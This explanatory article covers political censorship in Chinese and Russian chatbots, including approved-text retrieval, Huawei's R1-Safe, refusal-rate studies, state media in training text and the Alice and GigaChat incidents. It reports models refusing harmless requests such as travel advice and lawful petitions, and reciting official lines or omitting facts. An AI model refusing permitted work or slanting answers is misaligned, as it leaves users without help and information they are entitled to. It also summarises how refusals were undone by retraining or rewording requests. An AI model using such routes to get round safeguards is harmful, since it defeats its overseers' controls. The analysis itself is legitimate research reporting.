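A chatbot that retrieves approved passages can base its answers on official wording. When a user asks about data security, it can paraphrase a government report instead of relying on what it learned from the web during training. If it still says something wrong, staff can check the passages it used.

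Li Dong (2024), a librarian at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explains the reasoning behind such projects in *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考*, an article on building Chinese training collections. He writes that a model's political position depends mainly on the content of its training text, and that the quality of the training depends directly on how comprehensive the text is. These principles conflict because the easiest way to make a collection politically safe is to leave material out.

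Li, Feng and Huang (2025) argue in *Breaking through “data bottleneck” of AI large models* that Chinese collections of training text fall short in both quantity and quality. Most Chinese developers therefore add English text despite the political risk, according to a Financial Times story carried in AZERTAC's *China’s latest answer to OpenAI is ‘Chat Xi PT’*. To help them, an association aligned with the regulator released a collection of 100 million approved entries in December 2023. It draws heavily on regulations, policy documents and state media, and one of its files mentions Xi 86,314 times. The collection was for developers in general and is separate from the chatbot's seven databases.

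Nobody could train a capable chatbot on official documents of this kind alone, so builders add them to a general model. South-Central Minzu University gives unusually exact figures for a similar model, meant to promote a shared national identity among China's ethnic groups. Its team collected about 13 million characters of party policy, textbooks and history, 44 million of laws and academic papers, and 40 million from websites, together equal to about 500 books of 200,000 characters each. The team further trained one of Alibaba's small Qwen models on this text and added retrieval.

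The university says that this effectively solved the problem of guiding the model's values. Further training on approved text should make official phrasing more likely. But 500 books are very little compared with the text Qwen was already trained on, and the new training does not erase what the model learned from it. When asked about a subject the approved books omit, the model may still draw on that earlier material.

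Zhang and Duan (2026), two scholars of Marxism at South China University of Technology, make a similar case for adapting general models to political education in *从“通用”到“垂直”*. They consider adapted models safer and more accurate in their subject than general ones, and point out that adapting an existing model takes little computing power. Such a model suits a teacher who wants an explanation of party doctrine, but is less helpful when the same teacher asks about a medical symptom or a foreign election, which the approved text may not cover. The model must then either decline to answer or rely on its general training, without approved text to keep the answer on message.

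### Whether the regulator released its chatbot

The institute's chatbot had very few users at first. Zhuang reported in *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought* that it was still in internal testing and that its code was closed. CDO Magazine's *China Introduces LLM Based on Xi Jinping’s Philosophy* adds that only designated users could try it by invitation. A person involved in the project told the Financial Times that it might be released more widely.

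It probably never did. The institute said it had built the bot mainly to demonstrate uses of AI in cybersecurity and information technology research, which does not require a large public. The regulator also did not promote the bot when it had a good opportunity. The Cyberspace Administration of China and National Development and Reform Commission's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) advise government offices on adopting AI but do not recommend any particular model. This is weak evidence by itself, since officials may not have wanted to favour one supplier, but a successful government chatbot would have been an obvious example to mention.

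The limited release was also a safety measure. The regulator called the system "secure and reliable". It ran on the institute's own server for a few invited users, so an embarrassing answer was unlikely to spread in screenshots as ChatYuan's did. The bot's clean public record is therefore weak evidence that the approved text kept it on message.

### Restricting the model or restricting its sources

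Huawei's R1-Safe has to identify which requests to refuse on any subject, and it can misclassify any of them. The institute controls its bot more through what staff put in the databases and who may use it. The bot needs less political judgment because its users mostly ask about internet policy.

Huawei's approach, unlike the institute's, suits a general chatbot for the public. But Huawei published the model's weights, and *DeepSeek-R1* warns that further training of a public model can undo its protections. Perplexity had already shown this by retraining the original R1. The institute kept its system on its own server, where only its staff could change it.

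Neither approach removes the need for controls outside the model. DeepSeek rated R1's safety much higher with its separate risk-control system than without it. A company offering R1-Safe to the public would have good reason to add a similar system, because disguised requests often succeed.

### A loss of less than 1%

Huawei reported that R1-Safe performed less than 1% worse than the original R1. The result is relevant to an old argument about whether a censored country can build good AI. Language Log, commenting on the Chinese government's political tests of models in 2024, predicted that the tests' basic premises would make China's AI efforts "end in abject failure".

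Huawei's result is strong evidence against that prediction, at least for control through post-training. Teaching a model to refuse certain requests apparently changes little of what it needs for mathematics or general knowledge. The retraining that removed R1's refusals did not harm its reasoning either. *中国における大規模言語モデルの革新と検閲* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2024), a study of innovation and censorship, found signs that Chinese developers were pursuing both higher test scores and the avoidance of sensitive questions, and Huawei's result suggests that they can achieve both.

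However, this figure covers only the loss from Huawei's additional censorship, because the company compared R1-Safe with a model that DeepSeek had already trained to follow the official line. It also leaves out anything lost earlier, when developers filter the pretraining text. Measuring that would require training two large models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, which would be very expensive.

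The AI Track's *Huawei and Zhejiang University Launch DeepSeek-R1-Safe at Huawei Connect 2025*, an article drafted with the help of AI, names three tests used on the model. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and C-Eval has Chinese exam questions. Jackson's description fits the first two, but she calls C-Eval a test of "counterfactual text generation", which is probably another translation error.

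A model can do well on all three without ever discussing a protest or criticising a leader. C-Eval includes questions on Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought, for which the official answer counts as correct. An average can also hide a loss concentrated in one area. On a test of 10,000 questions, a drop of one percentage point means 100 more wrong answers, and the score is the same whether they are scattered at random or all about modern Chinese history.

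The reported figures also do not measure how often R1-Safe refuses harmless requests, such as a student's question about how a law is made or a novelist's request for a scene at a demonstration. These exams do not test ordinary conversation, a skill that filters had weakened in XiaoIce.

A better test would be to ask a model the same factual questions about Chinese politics, history and current events before and after the retraining, and count the correct answers it lost. The loss can matter to people with no interest in politics. In July 2025, the lead poisoning of hundreds of children became a national scandal in China. When Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek about it, the chatbot gave the official line. That answer would not have been enough for a parent trying to find out whether a child was at risk, however well the model did in mathematics.

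## How often Chinese models comply when researchers test them

Huawei tested its own model, and the scandals over ChatYuan and the children's watches were each based on a handful of answers. To find out how often Chinese models follow the official line, outside researchers have asked many models the same questions and counted the refusals, errors and official slogans in the replies.

### Refusals and errors

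Pan and Xu tested nine widely used models from 2023 and 2025, four of them Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American (three of OpenAI's GPT models and two versions of Meta's Llama 2). The 145 questions covered events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China blocked individually before blocking the whole edition in 2015.

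When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. A reply counted as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", so a long reply that avoided the question counted as an answer.

Pan and Xu therefore also counted completely inaccurate replies, which lacked the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that she was arrested. DeepSeek's error rate was about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were no worse than the American models on this measure. But BaiChuan refused most questions, so it had fewer chances to get one wrong.

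Some wrong answers disputed the question's premise. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist. Another answer, to a question about internet censorship, left out the blocking system known as the Great Firewall and said that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". Other errors may be ordinary mistakes about people who seldom appear in the training text.

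Models also refused harmless questions. DeepSeek would not give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao.

Pan and Xu tested the models through developer interfaces, so these figures may understate censorship in the public apps. In manual tests, they saw Ernie Bot tell the user to change the subject and then erase the whole conversation.

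### Country of origin and language

Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between the two languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This suggests that the gaps censors have left in Chinese training text don't fully explain why Chinese models refuse more often. If they did, the language of the question should matter a great deal, since a question in Chinese draws more on Chinese text.

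Weaker technology or a different market could also make Chinese models less forthcoming. Pan and Xu tested this with 30 less sensitive questions, on topics people can look up on Baidu's censored search engine. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, which suggests that the companies restrict particular subjects. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, was also the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. The rules may therefore have caused the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins might explain its openness equally well.

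*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* reaches a different conclusion about language. It used 36,000 prompts asking models to write about 60 political issues. On issues related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights, the prompt's language affected the slant of the text more than the model's origin did. The two findings are compatible because Pan and Xu mainly counted refusals. A company can train its model to refuse in any language, whereas the slant of an answer probably depends more on what people have written in the language of the question.

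### Caution or politics

A model that often refuses political requests may refuse other requests just as often. In a September 2026 study, Liu and colleagues compared how models respond to political and non-political requests of similar severity. They gave 58 harmful political requests and 58 harmful non-political ones to each of four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

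The researchers analysed the answers with a method called difference-in-differences. Let *C*p and *C*n be the shares of political and non-political requests that the Chinese models refused, and *U*p and *U*n the same shares for the American models. The estimate is

*D* = (*C*p − *C*n) − (*U*p − *U*n).

Each bracket is how much more often a group of models refuses political requests than other harmful ones. Subtracting one from the other removes any general caution that applies equally to both kinds of request. Suppose the Chinese models refused 70% of the political requests and 90% of the others, while the American models refused 40% and 80%. *D* would then be −20 − (−40), or 20 percentage points. In this invented example, both groups refuse political requests less often than other harmful ones, but the gap is 20 points smaller for the Chinese models.

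The actual estimate was 18.4 points, which seems to support the idea that Chinese models are especially strict about politics, but it depends heavily on which American models are compared. It falls to 16.8 points without GPT-4o and to −0.9 without both GPT-4o and Gemini.

This is also a poor test of obedience to Beijing because a Chinese censor has no obvious reason to object to all of the political requests. They came from a benchmark of requests for help with authoritarian rule, such as manipulating an election, censoring the press or building a personality cult.

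### Seventy ways to divide eight models

Origin is a property of a model, so for this comparison the study has only eight cases, however many questions it asks. Liu and colleagues tested whether the gap could be a coincidence by treating the labels "Chinese" and "American" as if someone had handed them out at random. The number of ways to choose four of eight models for the Chinese label is

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70.

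They calculated *D* for each of the 70 divisions. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a *D* at least as large as the real one. Because the real division is one of the 70, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/70, or about 0.014. It would be 1/70 even if the Chinese models refused every political request, the American models refused none, and both groups treated other requests alike.

The study's p-value was 0.243, because 17 of the 70 divisions, including the real one, produced a gap of at least 18.4 points. If origin made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about one time in four. For the p-value to fall below the customary limit of 0.05, the real division would have had to rank among the top three.

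The figure of 1/70 is for a one-sided test, which checks only whether the political gap is larger among Chinese models. A two-sided test could not give a p-value below 2/70, or about 0.029, because swapping all the labels turns *D* into −*D*.

Testing more models would lower these limits, but asking more questions would not. With five models in each group, there would be 252 divisions and a one-sided minimum p-value of about 0.004. Removing GPT-4o and Gemini raises the minimum to 0.067, because the remaining four Chinese and two American models allow only 15 divisions. The estimate of −0.9 therefore does not prove that Chinese models treat politics like any other subject.

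### The same request in Beijing and Washington

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues avoids most of this problem by comparing each model with itself. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The table gives the share of requests that each group of models refused in English.

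| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models' refusal rate was about 62 percentage points higher when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign democracy. A model that was cautious about petitions in general would have refused both kinds of request. Kimi, for instance, offered a practical framework for a petition in a Canadian city but refused to do so for Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels.

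The American models also had a gap for China, of about 23 points, although no Chinese regulator licenses them. Subtracting this from the Chinese models' gap leaves about 39 points, which is a fairer measure of how the Chinese models differ. The experiment also included no other authoritarian country. Some models may refuse to help organise a petition in Beijing because it could get the user into trouble, and they might refuse for Riyadh too.

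Liu and colleagues also varied whether the requests supported or opposed the government, and whether they only expressed an opinion or asked for help mobilising people. This let them separate criticism from organising. The table below shows the Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over all three settings.

| Request | Expressing an opinion | Mobilising people |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
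| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The refusal rate rose by 27 percentage points on average when a request involved mobilising people, and by 15 when it involved opposing the government. For matched non-political activities, mobilising raised the rate by only 8 points. The models refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. This resembles an older finding that censors on Chinese social media often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring people together.

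Yet the models also refused 42% of the requests that merely criticised a government, so their refusals were broader than the pattern on social media. They could distinguish criticism from mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four recognised 95% of the political criticism as involving no mobilisation. Doubao sometimes refused even to classify them.

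By refusing to help write so much criticism, chatbots suppress opposition but also deprive the government of useful information. Public complaints reveal local corruption and failed policies that officials might otherwise conceal, which is one reason authoritarian rulers tolerate some of them.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of mobilisation was almost unchanged, but the gap between China and foreign democracies shrank to about 20 points. The Chinese models also deflected more often, avoiding helping without openly refusing (for example, by recommending official channels) in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% in English. Counting these answers as refusals widens the gap in Chinese, but it remains smaller than in English.

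Many refusals were easy to get around. In a separate test, a program rewrote each refused request in up to 64 ways while keeping its purpose. This got the Chinese models to help with 74.5% of the English requests they had first refused. These results are preliminary, but Huawei's own test of R1-Safe showed the same weakness.

### Reciting the official position

A model can also comply by answering with the official party position. Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published a test on 28 September 2026 that counted such answers as well as refusals. The test covered six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, and used 967 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship. An automatic grader sorted the responses into balanced explanations, official party positions, evasions and refusals.

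According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report on the test, 17% to 41% of the Chinese models' answers were balanced. The French company Mistral's Small model gave balanced answers 92% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 70% of the time. DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions.

Claude's score suggests that not every unbalanced answer reflects obedience to Beijing, since Anthropic has no Chinese regulator to satisfy. Aleph Alpha also has an interest in the result because it sells AI to governments and companies that want to avoid foreign suppliers, but it published its method and sample answers, so others can check the grading.

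The Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers to general questions unrelated to China, but they sometimes repeated the official line. When asked about censorship in the United States, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's management of the internet as a source of stability. An earlier study by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, found similar official phrases in answers about human rights and surveillance.

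The newest large comparison suggests that Chinese models now recite the official position more often than they refuse to answer. Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of open-ended questions to Chinese, American and other models in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed Beijing's position instead.

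Chinese models did not comply every time. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and described extensive documentation by the United Nations, journalists and others. That answer would clearly depart from the official line in a public Chinese chatbot.

The results also varied with the test conditions. Most models were more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for the Chinese models. Chinese models were generally less favourable to Beijing when told that an American company was using them. They also refused less often and endorsed official positions less often when they ran inside software for coding agents. When Ozerov allowed only "yes" or "no" answers, some results changed substantially, and more models reasoned about which answer they were expected to give.

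### What the rates measure

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) distinguish hard censorship, in which the user gets a refusal or an error message, from soft censorship, in which the model answers but leaves something out. A model can also repeat doctrine, in an answer that may be long and responsive but gives only the government's view.

Refusals are the easiest responses to count because they use a few stock phrases. But a refusal rate doesn't measure the quality of the remaining answers. It can even fall as control tightens, if a company trains its model to recite the official position instead of refusing.

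To measure omission, researchers have to decide what a complete answer would contain. Pan and Xu listed the essential facts for each question, while the 2025 audit of DeepSeek compared the model's answers with its reasoning. To measure doctrine, researchers have to judge which statements are official positions and which are simply true. The statement that China has lifted many people out of poverty, for example, is both the government's position and accurate.

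Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It refuses 20, avoids the sensitive part of another 20, recites the official position on 40 and gives a balanced account of the last 20. A study could correctly report that the model refused 20% of the questions, failed to help with 40% or failed to give a balanced answer to 80%. A Chinese official might approve of all 80 unbalanced responses, or might object to the 20 refusals if they concerned subjects that a chatbot has to discuss.

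Published refusal rates for DeepSeek's models vary widely. The models refused outright on 1.9% of topics in the 2025 audit, about 36% of the time in Pan and Xu's study, and on about two-thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions. DeepSeek may have become stricter, but the tests also differed. The audit asked R1 to comment on social issues, Pan and Xu asked about dissidents and banned events, and Aleph Alpha tested a newer model with its own questions. Averaging the three rates would therefore not give the refusal rate of any real model.

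Combining the raw answers would not help either. Pan and Xu collected about 14,500 replies from most models by repeating 145 questions, so their replies would far outweigh Aleph Alpha's 967 despite covering far fewer questions. The rate also depends largely on which questions are asked. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from media close to the Chinese state. The models repeated the claims or evaded the question 60% of the time in English and 67% in Mandarin. These rates don't measure how often the models mislead people in general, because the test covered only ten pieces of propaganda.

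Even a single study can give different results depending on how refusals are scored. Ozerov's scale runs from −1 for the least favourable view of China to +1 for the most favourable, and readers of the published chart can choose to count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or exclude it. This choice can considerably change the score of a model that refuses as often as DeepSeek's.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, because every model gets the same questions and the same grading. Across the studies, Chinese models criticise the Chinese government less readily than most Western models do, but the results don't provide a single compliance rate for Chinese AI.

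### State media in foreign training data

A government can also influence models it does not regulate, because companies everywhere train on text from the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports six connected studies of this influence.

Researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long passages from two sets of articles. One set was about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and the other was about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. More than 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the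 matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the scripted text had spread to other sites before it entered the collection.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues tested whether it contained the same material. They gave commercial models the first ten words of phrases typical of Chinese state media and asked for the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases word for word, which suggests that the phrases were in their training text.

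The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers trained separate copies of an open-weight Llama 2 model, whose original training data included little Chinese, on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same topics, or on ordinary Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the copy trained on the most scripted news called China a democracy.

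This is the paper's best evidence that state media can cause the slant, because the researchers controlled the training. But a small model that knows little Chinese is easier to sway than a large one, so the experiment does not show how strong the effect is in ChatGPT or Claude.

Waight and colleagues compared commercial models' answers to the same question in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who saw both answers in one language and did not know which was which, judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance. The pattern also held for questions from real users about Xi or the party. A "more favourable" answer may still be critical, since the judges only compared two answers. In an example from ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading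 govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, ChatGPT said in English that people do not generally consider China a democracy, but in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

Ozerov suggests another explanation for the difference, that a model may infer from the language where the user lives and adapt its answer to that audience. Some models did change their answers when told where they were being used. Both explanations can be true, because a model must have learned somewhere what a mainland Chinese audience expects to read.

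The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. China and Russia were not among them. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. This is only a correlation. Fortune (2026) notes that the research does not show Beijing deliberately manipulating American models. The state wrote the articles for human readers, and the companies collected them along with other text.

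Models may also pick up the party line by training on other models' output. Aleph Alpha found it in 17% of the answers of Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia, according to Jarvis AI. Aleph Alpha traced this to about 3,500 training examples that DeepSeek and Qwen models had helped produce. These made up less than 0.04% of the 9.3 million examples, so the explanation is uncertain. State media in the model's earlier training text could also have contributed.

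### Chatbots that decline to criticise restrictive leaders

American models may also refuse requests that a foreign government would dislike, even when the user lives in a free country. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds but does not direct, investigated this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (July 2026). It tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI by asking them in English, from an Australian internet address, for material such as protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments.

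Meta's Oversight Board chose five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that permit it (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). According to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*, the models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% about the second. Claude, for example, agreed to write a critical pamphlet about Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one about the leader of China, the king of Thailand or the crown prince of Saudi Arabia.

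The Board called the result "censorship by proxy" in a statement summarised in MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026), but it could not determine the cause. It suggested that the models might have absorbed bias from their training text, or that the companies had weighed their legal risks. The averages combine DeepSeek's models with American ones, so they do not show how much each company contributed to the gap.

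In the experiment on petitions, American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy, which could have been a reaction to China alone. But the Board compared five restrictive countries with five permissive ones and also found refusals over Thailand and Saudi Arabia. This makes it more likely that the American models treat criticism as risky wherever a government punishes it.

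## Russian assistants accused of disloyalty for staying silent

Russian officials have publicly attacked chatbot companies for refusing political questions, although refusing is usually less risky than answering for a company in an authoritarian country. Their main target was Yandex, which runs the country's best-known search engine, and its voice assistant Alice (Alisa in Russian). Alice was state-approved only in the sense that officials, including President Vladimir Putin, tolerated it. Yandex showed him the app when he visited its headquarters in September 2017, a few weeks before the release.

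### Alice's first year

Alice came out on 10 October 2017, two months after Tencent removed BabyQ, and users soon asked it about politics. Global Voices' *Russians Are Receiving Some Uncanny Answers From Alisa* collected some of the replies. When a user asked whether Russia "will be free", a slogan of opposition protests, Alice answered, "Oh. I want to believe so." When another asked when Putin would leave, it replied, "Never, obviously". It told a third that it viewed America positively and Russia neutrally.

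These answers were hardly dissent, and some had no clear political meaning. When the independent television channel Dozhd, known in English as TV Rain, asked Alice who owned Crimea, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014, it replied, "It's yours," which a Russian would take as the official line and a Ukrainian as the opposite.

Within two weeks, users were reporting harsher answers. EWDN's *After praising stalinism, Yandex's AI assistant takes on Putin* reports that a Facebook user found Alice "felt positively" about Stalin's repressions of the 1930s. Alice also said that people should put up with domestic violence. According to a headline listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 58*, Alice called it necessary to shoot "enemies of the people". Approving of the repressions also departed from the official line, since Putin opened a memorial to their victims in Moscow that month.

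Yandex admitted that Alice had offended users "in a few cases". The company said it reviewed all feedback and made changes so that the reported answers would not appear again. It did not explain how Alice worked. Its technology chief, Mikhail Parakhin, had said only that nobody programmed the answers in advance and that the same question could produce different answers.

Correcting Alice's answers after users complained did not stop it from giving new ones that departed from the official line. When a Twitter user asked in the summer of 2018 why Putin lies, Alice replied that he "landed in the Kremlin by accident" and that lying was a habit. When asked "Why is Putin a thief?", it answered that rumours put his wealth at no less than $300 billion. Alice probably retrieved both replies from the web, since it could search online and they read like passages from a website.

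EWDN reports that on 6 August 2018 Alice suddenly stopped answering questions about Putin and instead suggested discussing something else or searching for the answer on Yandex. Turing Robot had changed BabyQ in much the same way. No Russian official is known to have objected to Alice's silence in 2018.

### Medvedev's three questions

By 2024, Alice used YandexGPT, a large language model Yandex had introduced the year before. In May, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, complained about it on Telegram. The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot* describes his questions.

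Medvedev had asked when the United States passed a law allowing the seizure of Russian assets, and where to find a monument to Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist who fought the Soviet Union and collaborated with the Nazis, and Moscow portrays Ukraine's current government as his followers. The chatbot replied, "I'm still just learning and I don't want to look stupid." He then asked for the straight-line distance from Kyiv to Belgorod, a Russian city that Ukraine often shells. It gave the correct figure, 429 km, but would not answer when he repeated the question.

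None of these questions requires an opinion, and a plain answer to the one about Bandera would have suited Medvedev. Dobrynin (2025) explains in *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI*, an article for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, that Alice caused offence because not acknowledging the monuments undermined the claim that Ukraine is full of Nazis. The subject evidently triggered the filter, regardless of which side the answer would help.

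The question about distance is the most informative because Alice answered it once and refused it once. A filter that banned either city's name would have blocked it both times. The earlier questions may have affected the result, or the program's checks may have been inconsistent. The refusal about the American law has a more innocent explanation, since Congress had passed the law only in April and a model trained before then could not have known the date.

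All this depends on the account of Medvedev, who wanted a confrontation with Yandex. But the Russian news site Meduza later found that Alice also refused to discuss Putin, so Medvedev did not invent its silence on politics.

Medvedev wrote that the refusals seriously undermined "our faith" in Yandex and gave grounds to regard its current managers as foreign agents. Russia uses that label against government critics and then bars them from running for office or publishing advertising. Reports differ on whether he called the chatbot or its creator a "terrible coward".

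The threat came only days after Yandex's co-founder Arkady Volozh, who lives in Israel, and his team gave up control of the company to a group of Russian investors, half of whom had ties to large oil and gas companies. Medvedev was therefore threatening managers who had stayed in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and The Bell observes that staying might no longer be enough to protect them.

### One answer or two

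Later that month, Valery Fadeyev, the head of the Presidential Human Rights Council, raised the same complaint at a forum in St Petersburg. He had asked Alice and Marusya, the assistant of the social media company VK, "Who does Donbas belong to?" and "What happened in Bucha?", and neither would answer. Donbas consists of Ukraine's eastern Donetsk and Luhansk regions, which Russia claims to have annexed. Bucha is a town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed civilians in early 2022, though Moscow denies this.

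Fadeyev preferred ChatGPT. He had expected propaganda from it, but found that it gave both sides' opinions. "It's pretty streamlined, but the answer is there," he said, as translated in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024). He said the issue was the nation's attitude to its history, not censorship.

Igor Ashmanov, another member of the council, wanted nearly the opposite. He saw no sense in telling a child that one source blames the Russians for Bucha while another calls the killings an American and Ukrainian fake. "The child should have one answer," he said, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions*. He thought even teenagers should not get several points of view on history.

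Yandex could not have satisfied both men, because Ashmanov used the two-sided answer that impressed Fadeyev as an example of what not to say. Both men sat on the same presidential council and spoke at the same event, so even a company that wanted to obey would have had to guess which of them better represented the Kremlin.

Other demands went beyond the official line. In December 2024, the nationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin called for a Russian AI that would answer "without thinking" when asked who owns Crimea, Kyiv, Kharkiv and Odesa. Russia has not formally annexed the last three.

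### Why Yandex preferred silence

Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's director of AI development, answered Fadeyev at the forum. He said the company could tolerate mistakes on some topics but could face criminal prosecution over others. "Avoiding an answer is the best thing we can do right now," he said, because a wrong answer would most likely get the service banned.

The question about Bucha shows why Alice stays silent. An accurate answer blames Russian soldiers, and Russia's criminal code punishes what it calls false information about the army. A two-sided answer carries the same risk because it includes the same accusation. Repeating the official claim that the massacre was staged would be legally safe, but Alice would have to repeat it nearly every time, because a prosecutor could use any answer that departed from it.

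The choice can be put as a simple inequality. Let *p* be the chance that an attempted answer is forbidden, *L* the cost to the company of a forbidden answer, and *s* the cost of refusing. Silence is cheaper as long as

*s* < *p* × *L*.

Before May 2024, *s* was close to zero, because a refusal might annoy a user but broke no law. Medvedev's threat raised *s*. Yandex could also lower *p* by training its model to give the official answer more reliably, which would make speaking safer without a change in the law. Kraynov's "right now" suggests that he saw silence as temporary.

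China gives companies a numerical limit on refusals, whereas Yandex and VK had to work out from speeches and Telegram posts how many refusals were too many. The Moscow Times could not establish whether anyone from VK took part in the discussion. None of the reports mentions a penalty against either company.

### Refusals in 2024's models

The most extensive test of Russian models used versions from late 2024, about half a year after the dispute. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 14 models from several countries responded to "Tell me about" followed by the name of a political figure. The 2,371 names included politicians, activists and diplomats. The researchers prompted each model in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supported, and kept about 156,000 responses.

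Only 3.3% of all responses were refusals, but YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat refused very often in Russian. Respublica's *Censored AI*, an article hostile to the Russian government, puts YandexGPT's rate in Russian at 27%. Both models also refused most often when the person was born in Russia. Noels and colleagues think the companies may have adapted their controls to a Russian audience, but that doesn't explain why YandexGPT's refusal rate was also high in Spanish.

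When a model gave exactly the same refusal for many different names, the researchers treated it as a prepared message that had replaced the model's own answer. Both Russian models did this, which suggests separate filtering software. YandexGPT also gave many refusals in varied wording, and these more likely came from its training. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of the American president at the time, it replied that many websites had information on the topic and offered a link to Yandex search. Alice had deflected questions about Putin in the same way in 2018.

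Some of these refusals may reflect only a lack of information, because responses stating that the model had no information on an obscure politician also counted as refusals. People born in Russia include ministers, generals and exiled critics, so the figures do not show whether the silence mainly protected the government or hid its opponents. The silence continued in late 2024 despite the officials' complaints, at least in the versions tested.

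### GigaChat's recommended reading

GigaChat is closer to the state than Alice, since the government owns its developer, Sberbank, the country's largest bank. In 2025, it was also part of Max, an app that officials were promoting as the national messenger. That August, GigaChat got into trouble for giving an answer rather than for staying silent.

According to Meduza's *Commitment to providing facts without bias* (2025), the pro-war blogger Ivan Dymov asked GigaChat to recommend "objective, independent" media in Russian. The list included Meduza, which Russia has banned as an "undesirable organization", and The Bell, which it calls a foreign agent. Konstantin Pridybaylo of the state broadcaster RT asked for bloggers to follow. His screenshot shows the chatbot suggesting several critics of the war and Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader who had died in a Russian prison the year before.

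The evidence is unusually good for an incident of this kind. Two supporters of the government published the answers, and they had little reason to invent praise for its critics. Journalists at The Bell then tried a similar request and received another list with banned outlets. The Bell and Meduza gain from the story because a state bank's chatbot had recommended them, but The Bell also reported that, a day after its first story, GigaChat had been fixed and was suggesting the state news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti instead.

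Dymov's wording probably explains the original answer. Writers often call outlets such as Meduza independent but seldom say this of state news agencies, so a model that has learned which words go together will name outlets like Meduza. The repaired chatbot recommended the state agencies but no longer called its recommendations independent.

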